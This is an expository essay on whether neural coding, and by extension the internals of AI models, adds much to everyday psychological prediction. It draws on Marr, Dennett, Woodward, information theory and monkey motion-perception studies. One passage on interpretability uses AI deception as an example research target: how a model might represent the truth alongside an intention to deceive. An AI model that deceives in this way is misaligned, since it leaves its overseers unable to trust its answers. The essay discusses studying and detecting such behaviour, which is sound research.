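# Neuroscience as a guide to psychology and to AI systems, and the limits of analogies from neural coding

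## What neural coding is, and the argument that it tells us little about people

Neural coding is the study of how the activity of neurons relates to stimuli, actions or other quantities, and how researchers can read those quantities from that activity. Much of the work concerns the senses and the control of movement. Neurons bring about everything a person thinks and does, but some philosophers and psychologists think progress on the neural code will do little to improve psychology, including the informal psychology people use to predict one another. The same doubt arises about artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI.

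One morning, a colleague reads that the two o'clock meeting has moved to Room 12. Anyone who knows that she has read this, wants to attend and is usually punctual will expect to find her there at two. A recording of her neurons from that morning would usually add nothing useful to this prediction. An analyst would have to work back from electrical pulses to the facts that she understood the message and intends to act on it, which the person at the next desk already knows. The recording might help in an unusual case, for instance if she misread the room number or is hiding that she doesn't intend to come.

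The person at the next desk predicts and explains what people do by their beliefs, desires, habits and situation. Philosophers call this everyday psychology "folk psychology".

### Spikes, tuning curves and codes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a short electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fiber. A neuron's spikes look much alike whatever triggers them, so the information must lie in which neurons fire, how often, and when. The simplest measure is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. For example, an experimenter can show an animal dots drifting in various directions and plot the neuron's average rate for each direction.

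Even when a neuron's tuning curve is known, a single firing rate can fit more than one direction of motion. Suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes per second when the dots move right, 20 when they move diagonally up and to the right or down and to the right, and 5 when they move left. A rate of 20 could then mean either diagonal. Adding a second neuron that prefers upward motion would distinguish the two, and more neurons would help average out the variation in firing from one trial to the next, so researchers usually look for a code spread over many neurons. One way to read such a code is to treat each neuron as an arrow that points in its preferred direction and is as long as its firing rate, then add the arrows to get a sum called the population vector. If four neurons that prefer up, right, down and left fire at 30, 30, 10 and 10 spikes per second, the sum is 20 up and 20 right, so it points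 diagonally up and to the right.

Research on neural codes covers encoding and decoding. Encoding models describe how neural activity depends on a stimulus. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, writes this relationship as neural response = f(external state). Decoding models use neural activity to infer the stimulus that caused it or predict the movement that will follow. Some already let a computer move a cursor or a robotic arm using signals from electrodes in the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Others use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at or the subject they have in mind.

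### Marr's three levels

Neurons are only one level at which we can describe a system that processes information. David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s, set out the levels that most later discussion uses. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) explains them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, including how the machine writes numbers down. A register might use decimal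 digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The bottom level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register with entirely different parts. Two of Marr's contemporaries built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

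Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, and that the top one matters most. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, whose structure makes sense once one knows some aerodynamics. *Vision* (Marr, 1982), which opens with this chapter, likewise argues that nobody should try to understand the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies, through the transistors of the computer that runs it. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gave an earlier version with four levels, including a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories, and already described the top level as the most neglected and the most important.

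Marr still thought neuroscience could explain some facts about vision. He thought some belong mainly to the bottom level, such as the afterimage of a light bulb, or the fact that a mixture of three primaries can match any color, which is mostly because the eye has three types of cone cell. The Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations as one looks at it, needs explaining at more than one level. Part of the explanation must be a circuit with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied by an account that left out the drawing's two possible three-dimensional readings.

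### Artificial neurons and interpretability

An artificial neuron is a small calculation named after the cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called its activation. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation here would also be 0.5. A large model contains billions of weights, which training adjusts automatically in small steps to improve the model's outputs. The weights and activations are the model's internals. Its developers can read and change every one of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

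Interpretability research explains AI models by examining these internals. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's aim as an explanation that people can understand of why a model produces the outputs it does. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the parts and steps that produce an output. He and colleagues want the field to borrow Marr's levels, and they use deception as an example. At the top level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what would make it lie or answer truthfully. At the middle level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two into an answer. At the bottom level, they would ask which layers and units carry out these steps. He and colleagues judged that interpretability researchers had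 spent most of their effort at the bottom level and comparatively little at the top, the same imbalance Marr had complained of in brain science.

### The skeptical argument

The case against neural coding as a guide to people starts from how well everyday psychology works. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how we predict what a person will do. We treat her as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe, given her place in the world, and then what she ought to want, and predict that she will act to get what she wants based on what she believes. Dennett thought that this method works on people almost all the time, so smoothly that we hardly notice using it.

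Eronen and Bringmann, in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior*, give the fullest recent statement of the skeptical case. Their examples are as plain as the meeting in Room 12. Someone whose partner calls "bye!" and turns around can predict that the partner will walk out and shut the door. When a traffic light turns green, the waiting pedestrians will cross, though nobody would start walking if the same light changed color in a lecture hall. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

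1. What people do in ordinary life depends on higher-level states: their beliefs, desires and habits, and the situation they are in.
2. Other people can learn about these states without neural data, by watching, listening and asking.
3. Once someone knows these states, further detail about neurons adds little.
4. Neural coding is therefore a poor guide to everyday psychology.

This argument is consistent with beliefs depending on the brain. Eronen and Bringmann say explicitly that their view is about explanation and leaves open what mental states are made of.

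Eronen and Bringmann argue that culture makes people predictable by teaching them shared rules. Children learn how they ought to think and act in given situations, and adults correct them when they don't. The colleague, for example, goes to Room 12 partly because people who accept invitations are supposed to turn up. They offer this account in answer to the worry that Premise 2 looks too easy, since a person might be thinking so many things at any moment that nobody should be able to work out the right one. On this account, the shared rules do not show up in a brain state.

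Premise 2 is weaker where people conceal things or do not know their own minds. Dennett describes a tempting argument that a belief that there is milk in the fridge must come down to some physical state of the brain, so a good enough physiology could establish whether a person holds it even if the person kept silent or lied. Dennett did not accept this picture of belief. But if a brain measurement could do that, it would supply the information that premise 2 assumes people can get more easily.

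The argument depends most on premise 3. In its strict version, which the philosopher James Woodward calls conditional irrelevance, neural detail makes no difference to the outcome once the higher-level facts are held fixed. The argument requires only that the difference be small, and whether it is small has to be measured. The relevant quantity is added prediction, which is how much a new measurement improves a forecast already based on information that is easier to get.

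The premise allows that people's behavior could be predicted from physics. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* includes part of a story by Dennett in which a Martian and an Earthling compete at making predictions. They hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen and tell the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. From her side of the call alone, the Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who understood people purely as physical objects could in principle make the same prediction, but would have to follow an immense number of particles across town.

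Extending the argument to AI takes a further premise, which can be false even if all the others are true:

5. The internals of an AI model stand to its behavior as neurons stand to a person's behavior, so knowing them adds equally little.

Dennett (1971) set an early precedent for this in *Intentional Systems*, observing that the best chess computers of the day had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent did better to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to play it.

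Scott Alexander's more recent essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lends the comparison some support on different grounds. Alexander objects to dismissing language models as mere predictors of the next word or word fragment. He argues that the low-level description is equally strange for brains and for models, and equally unlike thinking as either would ordinarily describe it. In his example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude detects that a line of text is about to end. They found that the model represents positions along the line on helices in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the helices to compare one number with another. Alexander adds that nobody could have discovered the helices by asking Claude about them in conversation. This counts against premise 5 as much as for it, because it makes the internals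 look remote from everyday description but also means that they contain information that questioning the model does not reveal.

### Predicting, explaining and intervening

The conclusion that neural coding is a "poor guide" does not specify what one wants guidance for. A finding can be useful because it improves a forecast, explains how something comes about, or shows where to act to change the result, and a finding that does one of these may not do the others. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning are borrowing from each other, illustrates the difference with L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The drug can also cause headaches, so a program might use a patient's headaches to forecast that the symptoms will ease. But the headaches do not explain the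 improvement, and treating them with a painkiller will not ease the Parkinson's symptoms. Dopamine explains the improvement, and it is also what a doctor would need to change to bring the improvement about.

Scientists can predict a system's behavior well, and even observe all of its parts, yet understand little about how it works. Chirimuuta borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. A simple model of a neuron in the visual system passes, because anyone who knows the model can say that more light in the region that excites the neuron will raise its response. An oracle that gave perfect forecasts without reasons would fail. Chirimuuta also quotes the theoretical neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who wrote in 2015 that researchers know every connection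 in an artificial network, the behavior of every unit and the network's entire training history, but still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works.

For intervention, the useful description depends on what needs to change. Dennett noted that a person reasons about a chess computer's goals when playing against it, its program when redesigning it, and its physical state when repairing it. Only the physical description predicts breakdowns. Most people, most of the time, deal with their colleagues as the opponent deals with the computer, so a colleague who wanted the woman in the example to go to a different room would send her another message. If a brain tumor were destroying her memory, another message would not help, and her doctors would need to know what was happening in the tissue. The argument from premises 1 to 4 is therefore strongest for predicting what healthy people will do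 in familiar situations. It applies much less to explaining how people do what they do, and less still to deciding what to do when something fails.

### Ballistics, and the view from below

A version of the argument appears in the rationalist community, which grew up online around writing on human reasoning and AI. One forum commenter was answering the idea that psychology has nothing useful to offer about behavior until someone can restate it in terms of neurobiology. The commenter replied that one might as well say ballistics has nothing useful to offer about missiles until someone restates it in terms of relativistic gravity. Missiles do miss, but the way to make them miss less often is better ballistics, not a deeper theory of gravity. Another participant added that psychology is "soft" because it works with approximations, which make it usable on a human timescale.

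The comparison is about usefulness, and it is easy to push too far. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Reductionism*, recalls arguing with a man who said he had been a Navy gunner and who insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells. Yudkowsky replied that the relativistic answer is always more accurate, though it might arrive too late to be useful. *Reductionism* also gives the example of a Boeing 747. A quark-level model of the aircraft would be more accurate than an aerodynamic one, but no computer could store it, let alone run it. On this view, the different levels exist only in people's models of the airplane, and the airplane itself has a single level.

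For a shell moving at a kilometer per second, special relativity makes a difference of about one part in a hundred billion, or less than a thousandth of a millimeter over a range of thirty kilometers. A gunner can ignore relativity because physicists can calculate how little it matters. Nobody has derived beliefs and desires from the behavior of neurons in the way that physicists derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's, so nobody can state a comparable limit on what neural detail would add to a forecast about a person. The commenter who compared psychology to gunnery conceded that the argument fits psychology less well, because neurobiology often does help people achieve psychological results, for example through medical technology, which is a case of intervention.

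The opposing view is that the best explanations of behavior lie at the lower levels, in neurons, genes and biochemistry. Eronen and Bringmann call this explanatory reductionism and regard it as dominant in practice. They name among its defenders the philosopher John Bickle and two successive directors of the US National Institute of Mental Health, Thomas Insel and Joshua Gordon. The institute is the world's largest funder of mental health research, and for decades it has strongly favored neuroscience and genetics over more traditional psychological research. Explanatory reductionism is a stronger position than Yudkowsky's, because a person can think that everything about an airplane follows from its particles and still rely on aerodynamics to understand it.

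Explanatory reductionism has had real successes. In 1953 Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small dark disc moving to and fro. Frogs that see such a disc turn toward it and snap, so single cells in the eye seemed to contain much of the machinery for catching flies. By 1972 Barlow was proposing that a description of how nerve cells respond to and influence one another is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr at first shared the excitement, but lost it when the 1970s brought no similar discoveries about higher vision. He wrote that finding a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother would show that the cell existed, but not why it existed or how the brain could build it from the cells that feed it.

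Mirror neurons are a later test of the same hope. In the early 1990s Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma found neurons in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw another do so. Researchers later proposed that these cells partly explain empathy, imitation, language learning and autism. Eronen and Bringmann object that a cell's firing pattern does not reveal its function. In one study, the cells began to fire at the sight of pliers after the monkeys had watched experimenters use them. In people the evidence is mostly indirect, because the smallest region that functional brain scans can usually measure contains at least 100,000 neurons, and even in the relevant areas of the monkey brain only about a third of the cells are mirror neurons. Reductionists can answer at least part of this by pointing out that few cognitive neuroscientists try to explain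 empathy from single cells, and that most look for mechanisms that span several levels, including neurons.

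## When higher-level facts make neural detail redundant

The skeptical argument depends on its third premise, that neural detail adds little once we know the higher-level facts about a person. In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) states exactly what would make such a premise true.

### Woodward's condition

One of Woodward's examples is a gas. A liter of oxygen contains about 2 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each. For most purposes an engineer needs only the pressure, volume and temperature. The molecules do matter, since speeding them all up raises the temperature. But if they move from one arrangement to another while the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas stay the same, its large-scale behavior also stays the same. Woodward calls the arrangement of the molecules conditionally irrelevant to that behavior.

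To apply the idea to people, let B be what a person does, M her mental state and N the detail of her neurons. N is conditionally irrelevant to B if changes in M can make a difference to B, changes in N can too, and, once M has a particular value, no further change in N compatible with that value makes any difference. In terms of probability, the last requirement is:

P(B | M, N) = P(B | M)

Someone who knows both the mental state (M) and the neural detail (N) should give the act (B) the same probability as someone who knows only the mental state. Philosophers say that M "screens off" N from B.

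The equation is about statistics, whereas Woodward's definition is about interventions, specifically what would happen to B if someone set M to a value and then altered N. A neural measurement can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that poor sleep raises the level of some chemical in the brain and also, by a separate route, makes people late. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, the chemical would then help predict who arrives on time, so the equation fails. But if changing the chemical alone had no effect on anyone's punctuality, it would be irrelevant in Woodward's sense. Suppose instead that a chemical hardly varies among healthy people. Measuring it would not improve predictions about them, yet a drug that pushed it far outside its usual range might stop them from getting out of a chair. The statistical version is therefore the one needed for forecasting, but explaining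 or changing behavior requires Woodward's.

Woodward accepts that the condition seldom holds perfectly. Even for a gas, a vanishingly small share of the possible molecular arrangements would make a difference. Whether the condition holds also depends on the outcome of interest. *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (Woodward, 2023) discusses experiments in which researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from their eyes reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see with it. They did as well as ordinary ferrets on some visual tasks, but differed from them on some that required fine discrimination. The cortical area they used was therefore irrelevant to their performance on some tasks but not on others.

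Woodward does not endorse premise 3. *Explanatory autonomy* says that fundamental physics is unlikely to improve psychological explanations of behavior, but that neurobiology plausibly makes a difference to many psychological phenomena even when the psychological facts are fixed. In those cases, an explanation that combined neurobiology and psychology would be better than a purely psychological one. The skeptical argument uses Woodward's concept but adds a claim about how often the condition nearly holds.

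### Measuring what neural detail adds

*Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) describes how easily the strict condition fails. Suppose that one mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.70 when a certain neural state underlies it, and 0.69 when a different one does. The neural detail then makes a difference, so the condition fails. Gebharter and Eronen expect such cases to be very common because the brain is so complex, though a difference of one percentage point would hardly matter to a skeptic.

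Information theory provides a way to measure such differences. It expresses uncertainty, written H, in bits. If a person will do one of two things, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit if the two acts are equally likely, as with a coin toss, and 0 if one of them is certain. What neural detail adds for someone who already knows the mental state is the further drop in uncertainty that it brings, called the conditional mutual information:

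I(B; N | M) = H(B | M) − H(B | M, N)

This measure is zero when the mental state screens off the neural detail, and it grows as the detail matters more. Gebharter and Eronen calculate it from the probabilities that hold when someone sets the variables, to match Woodward's definition. The ordinary probabilities are the right ones for forecasting.

An observer who knows nothing about the colleague thinks she is as likely as not to go to Room 12 at two o'clock, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. The observer then learns whether she believes there is a meeting there that she wants to attend. If she does, she is 95% likely to go, and if she doesn't, she is 95% likely to stay away, so 0.286 bits of uncertainty remain either way. A brain recording might then split the cases evenly into those where the forecast is 97% likely to be right and those where it is 93% likely. The uncertainty is 0.194 bits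 in the first half and 0.366 in the second, which averages 0.280. The recording has reduced the uncertainty by 0.006 bits, less than a hundredth of the reduction from learning her belief.

The 0.286 bits of uncertainty left by the belief are also the most that any neural recording could remove, however good it is. The better everyday psychology does at some task, the less neuroscience can improve on it. In Gebharter and Eronen's case, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69 leave plenty of uncertainty, but the neural detail removes almost none of it. If the two neural states are equally common, knowing which one is present adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

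The result changes when something breaks the link between belief and action. In a hypothetical hospital ward, every patient knows that there is an exercise class at two and wants to go. Half of them have a brain lesion, or have taken a drug, that leaves the belief and desire in place but usually stops them from acting on them. Of the unaffected patients, 95% will go, and of the affected ones, 5%. Someone who knows only what the patients believe and want can predict whether a given patient will go no better than chance, so one bit of uncertainty remains. A measurement that reveals who is affected reduces this to 0.286 bits. It therefore adds 0.714 bits of information, more than a hundred times as much as the recording of the colleague did.

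These figures are averages, which can hide rare cases. If only one person in a thousand were affected, the same measurement would add about 0.004 bits per person, even less than the recording of the colleague. But it would change the forecast for the affected person from 95% to 5%. That change matters to a doctor, but it need not matter to someone planning how many chairs to put out.

A defender of premise 3 might reply that the drug is part of the patient's situation and so belongs with the higher-level facts. This is reasonable for the drug, because anyone can read the patient's chart without recording from neurons. But if the defender can move every neural fact that turns out to matter into M, the premise becomes true by definition. To avoid this, the defender has to limit M in advance, as premise 2 does, to what other people can find out by watching, listening and asking. A lesion that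 shows up only on a scan then counts as neural detail.

### Why such regularities might exist

Beliefs predict behavior well even though the brains behind them differ greatly, and it is not obvious why. Fodor (1974) addressed this by considering the special sciences, meaning sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. He rejected many philosophers' inference that psychological theories must reduce to physical ones because everything psychology studies is part of what physics studies. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, recalls Fodor's example of paying for something. People have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing checks. Economists treat these as one kind, but they share no physical property that would make them a kind in physics. Similarly, many different brain states might all be the belief that the meeting is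 in Room 12. Philosophers call this multiple realization.

Multiple realization gives a reason to want psychological terms, but it does not make neural detail redundant. Woodward's 2023 comments include a science-fiction example in which everyday psychology is true of human brains only when their wiring and chemistry are in one very special condition, and of Martians' silicon brains only when they are in a different special condition. Beliefs would then have at least two realizations, but everyday psychology would break down in most humans and most Martians, and anyone who relied on it would have to keep checking the state of the brain. Conditional irrelevance requires much more, namely that no neural variation compatible with a belief makes a difference to the belief's effects.

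Multiple realization does not prevent lower-level explanation either. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) criticizes Fodor's argument and notes that reductionists usually hold that physics can explain every individual event that a special science can. Payments, for example, take many physical forms, but each one is a physical event with physical causes.

Woodward offers a better reason to expect at least some redundancy. Neurons fire partly at random, some die, and new connections form all the time, yet people keep their habits, opinions and way of walking. If behavior depended sensitively on such changes, creatures like us could not exist. Natural selection and learning both favor neural arrangements that keep behavior steady while the parts vary. This reasoning applies only to the variation that normally occurs within and between healthy brains. Strokes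 and sedatives take the brain outside the range in which selection and learning kept behavior steady, so we can't assume the same redundancy there.

Dennett's answer, in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, is that data contain a real pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every item. One of his illustrations is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, without calculating the state of any cell in between. If the glider runs into something, the shortcut fails and the predictor has to go back to calculating individual cells. Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as patterns of this kind in people's behavior. The intentional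 stance, his name for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent, uses these patterns.

Some of the patterns in people may exist because other people put them there. Eronen and Bringmann's point that culture makes people predictable draws on a proposal called mindshaping, which holds that humans survived by cooperating, for instance in hunting large animals, and that cooperation is easier among people who can anticipate one another. On this view, talk of beliefs and intentions then developed through cultural evolution partly to make people easier to predict, as well as to predict them.

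Mindshaping would help to explain why neural detail is so often redundant. An adult who corrects a child reacts to what the child does and knows nothing about the child's neurons, so children whose brains differ come under pressure to respond to the same situation in the same way. The proposal also suggests that these regularities should end where adults don't correct children. For example, nobody teaches children how bright a flash must be before they notice it, so differences between people in such matters are less likely to follow a shared rule.

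Eronen and Bringmann are right that shared rules themselves do not show up in a brain state, because they belong to a community. But part of the difference between someone who has learned a rule and someone who hasn't must lie in the brain. A neural measurement could in principle reveal whether someone had learned the rule, even if it could not show that the rule was binding.

### Churchland and Bickle

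Some philosophers think that everyday psychology does not deserve this much credit. Dewhurst's *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* recounts that Paul and Patricia Churchland regarded it as a primitive and largely unsuccessful theory of how the mind works, and argued that a theory drawn from a completed neuroscience should replace it, a position called eliminative materialism. In 1981 Paul Churchland objected that everyday psychology leaves much unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, learning and the ability to catch a ball on the run, and that it had changed little since the ancient Greeks. Fodor, by contrast, thought we have no conceivable alternative to everyday psychology.

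Most of Churchland's examples are failures of explanation, and premise 3 can hold despite them if everyday psychology forecasts well. Where it also predicts badly, neural data could add a lot. Friends of a man with depression might know what he believes and wants but have almost no idea whether a particular drug will help him, which would leave nearly one bit of uncertainty for some other measurement to remove. Successful forecasts about meetings and traffic lights are therefore no evidence about cases like his, though a brain scan might not remove the uncertainty either.

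Churchland's challenge is more radical if it means that there are no such things as beliefs, because then M does not stand for anything, and nothing can be redundant given M. Dewhurst describes some evidence that mental categories fit the brain badly. One region on the underside of the left hemisphere is active when people read words, classify animals by how they look, and handle information from sight and touch more generally. In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed a single function for it, "sensorimotor integration", and critics replied that a category so broad explains nothing.

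Dewhurst argues that the purpose of everyday psychology is to interpret, explain and predict the behavior of whole persons by attributing dispositions to them, not to describe the parts of the brain. On that view, the mismatch does not count against it. I(B; N | M) requires no more than this, since M can be any description that people apply consistently and that improves their forecasts. The mismatch is a problem for neural forecasting, however, because activity in a region with several functions is a poor sign of which one it is performing.

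John Bickle bases his reductionism on laboratory practice. Experimenters change a molecule or a type of cell and track the effect on an animal's behavior. In his main example, they disable a protein that neurons need to make lasting changes to their connections, and the mice remember a lesson shortly after training but not the next day. Bickle concludes that once scientists have the molecular account, the psychological one is useful only as a guide for further research.

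Experiments like this show that molecules are a good place to intervene. They do not refute premise 3, because the treatment changes the mouse's behavior by changing what it remembers. The neural change acts through M, just as speeding up the molecules of a gas acts through its temperature. An experiment would count against the premise only if it changed an animal's behavior without changing what the animal knows or wants, as the drug did on the imaginary ward.

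### What a complete description would contain

Reductionists have a more general reply. Most philosophers in this debate accept that a person's mental state cannot change unless something physical about the person changes too. If that is so, and N is a complete description of the physical state, then N already settles M. Adding the mental state to such a description could never improve a forecast:

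P(B | M, N) = P(B | N)

Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, set out this reasoning with graphs that show which variables depend on which. Fixing the physical state also fixes the mental state, and a variable with only one possible value cannot be correlated with anything. Gebharter and Eronen reach a similar result with their own measure. Convenience aside, a mental state can carry as much information about an effect as the neural state that realizes it, but never more. By this reasoning, everyday psychology can at best match the neural description, which happens when the mental state also screens off the neural detail.

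The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued on similar grounds that mental states, if they are distinct from physical ones, cause nothing, because the physical state is enough to bring about whatever happens next. Gebharter (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and Causal Bayes Nets*, found that two versions of this argument are valid under standard assumptions about causal graphs. Stern and Eva object that a missing arrow in one graph does not prove that there is no causal connection. Birth control pills, for example, raise the risk of blood clots directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. If the two effects canceled out, a graph of only pills and clots would have no arrow between them, although the pills do affect clotting. Likewise, a mental state might be a cause even if no arrow leads from it in a graph that includes its physical basis.

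Woodward grants that a complete physical description would leave nothing out, but replies that it would also show which details are irrelevant. Physics, for example, explains why engineers can ignore the positions of gas molecules. A complete neuroscience might similarly show that beliefs capture nearly everything about the brain that matters for whether someone goes to Room 12, or it might show that they miss a great deal. Both results are compatible with the claim that the complete description contains the mental facts.

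Having a theory that implies an answer is also different from having the answer. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why some materials superconduct, or carry current without resistance, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later explained it by working out what superconductivity depends on. In the case of people, nobody has even a complete description to work from. A recording from a few hundred neurons, or a scan that averages over many thousands, is not enough to determine what a person believes. Adding the belief to such a recording can therefore improve a forecast enormously, even though it could add nothing to a complete description.

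### Ill-behaved complexity

If nobody can use a complete description, neuroscientists might try to summarize the brain with a few quantities, as pressure and temperature summarize a gas. The number of neurons need not prevent this, since a liter of oxygen has more than two hundred billion times as many molecules as a human brain has neurons. But Eronen and Bringmann doubt that such quantities exist for the brain. Molecules of the same gas are alike, so averaging over them loses little of importance, whereas each neuron has its own developmental history and elaborate structure, and what it does depends on the circumstances. Even physicists needed centuries of work on concepts and measurement to find the right quantities, and Eronen and Bringmann think cognitive neuroscience puts too little effort into such work.

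Eronen and Bringmann call the worst case "ill-behaved complexity". The brain would be too complicated to predict neuron by neuron, and no larger-scale neural quantities would behave regularly enough to use in place of individual neurons. Woodward calls this possibility "model chaos", a term he takes from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff. They observed that if large things were sensitive to every small detail, an engineer would have to model the quarks in a bulldozer. Eronen and Bringmann's evidence includes a roundworm with only 302 neurons, whose behavior researchers still cannot reliably predict from its nervous system.

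Ill-behaved complexity would also make neural coding a poor guide to people, but for a different reason than premise 3. According to premise 3, neural detail adds little information about what a person will do. If the brain is ill-behaved, the detail may contain a great deal of information that nobody can extract. Better recording equipment and faster computers could make more of that information extractable, but they would not make neural detail more informative if premise 3 is right.

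The strongest forms of the two ideas are also hard to reconcile. If beliefs depend on the brain and predict behavior well, grouping brain states by the belief that accompanies them must predict behavior equally well, so at least one useful way of summarizing the brain would exist. That summary might have no simple description in terms of firing rates or regions, and Eronen and Bringmann suggest that the useful quantities, if anyone finds them, may turn out to be psychological. Beliefs may also depend partly on a person's surroundings, in which case brain states alone would not be enough to define the groups. Either way, researchers would first have to find out what people believe by asking or watching them, and could then predict those people's behavior without the neural measurement. The measurement could become useful later, with someone unable or unwilling to answer.

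## How far neural codes predict perception and choice

In research on the senses, experimenters choose what an animal sees, so they can look for the corresponding neural activity without first finding out what the animal believes. The animal can also make the same simple judgment thousands of times. If neural codes predict behavior well anywhere, they should do so here.

### How finely spikes can separate two stimuli

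Suppose a neuron fires at an average rate of f(x) spikes per second when dots drift in direction x. The function f is the neuron's tuning curve. If an observer counts the spikes for T seconds, the count varies between trials even when the direction stays the same. The simplest model of this variation is Poisson firing, in which spikes arrive at random and independently of one another. The mean and variance of the count are then both T f(x).

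If the direction changes by a small angle δ, the average count changes by T f′(x) δ, where f′(x) is the slope of the tuning curve. An observer can start to detect the change reliably when it is about as large as the typical random variation in the count, which is the square root of T f(x). Setting the two equal gives:

δ = 1 / √J(x), where J(x) = T f′(x)² / f(x)

Statisticians call J the Fisher information. It measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on x, and its unit here is one over degrees squared, not bits. In general, it is the variance of the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of the data changes with x. For a Poisson count n, that rate of change is (n − T f) f′/f. Since n has variance T f, the rate of change has variance T f × (f′/f)² = T f′²/f, as before. No unbiased estimate of x from the count can have a typical error smaller than 1/√J.

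Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second, on a part of its tuning curve where the rate rises by 1 spike per second for each degree. In half a second it fires 10 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Each degree adds half a spike, so the direction has to change by about 6.3 degrees to move the average by one standard deviation. The formula gives the same result, since J = 0.5 × 1² / 20 = 0.025 and 1/√0.025 is about 6.3. Given one spike count from each of two directions that far apart, the observer could tell which was which about three-quarters of the time.

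J depends on the slope of a neuron's tuning curve, so a neuron contributes almost nothing to fine judgments at the peak of the curve, where the slope is near zero. The neurons that best separate two nearby directions prefer a direction some way to one side of them.

If 100 neurons like the one above varied independently, their Fisher information would add up to 2.5, and the smallest detectable change would fall to 0.63 degrees. But neighboring neurons share many of their inputs, so they tend to fire above or below their averages together. Suppose the spike counts of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.1. If the observer averages N neurons, the variance of the average is a single neuron's variance multiplied by 0.9/N + 0.1. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. With 100 neurons, the smallest detectable change is therefore 2.1 degrees instead of 0.63, and even a million neurons could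 not bring it below 2 degrees.

An observer can sometimes do better by subtracting than by averaging. If half of the neurons fire more as the direction turns clockwise and the other half fire less, subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels noise that raises every neuron's rate equally, and the threshold returns to about 0.6 degrees. Shared noise sets a hard limit only when it changes the rates in the same pattern as a real change in the stimulus would, because no method of reading the spikes can then tell the two apart.

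### Monkeys judging moving dots

William Newsome, Kenneth Britten, Anthony Movshon and their collaborators compared calculations of this kind with the performance of macaque monkeys. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reviews the early results. The researchers recorded from neurons in MT, an area of the visual cortex where most neurons respond to motion and have a preferred direction. A monkey kept its eyes on a small spot of light while a patch of dots flickered for two seconds. Some dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then looked toward one of two lights to report the direction and received a drop of water or juice if it was right. The experimenters controlled the difficulty by changing the coherence, the proportion of dots that moved together.

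Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, compared how well a monkey judged the direction of a patch of moving dots with how well an observer could judge it from the spikes of a single neuron in that monkey. On average, the neurons were about as sensitive as the monkeys. The comparison somewhat favored the neurons, because the experimenters had matched the position, size and speed of the patch to each cell. An observer who counts spikes for the full two seconds may also use evidence that arrived after the monkey had decided.

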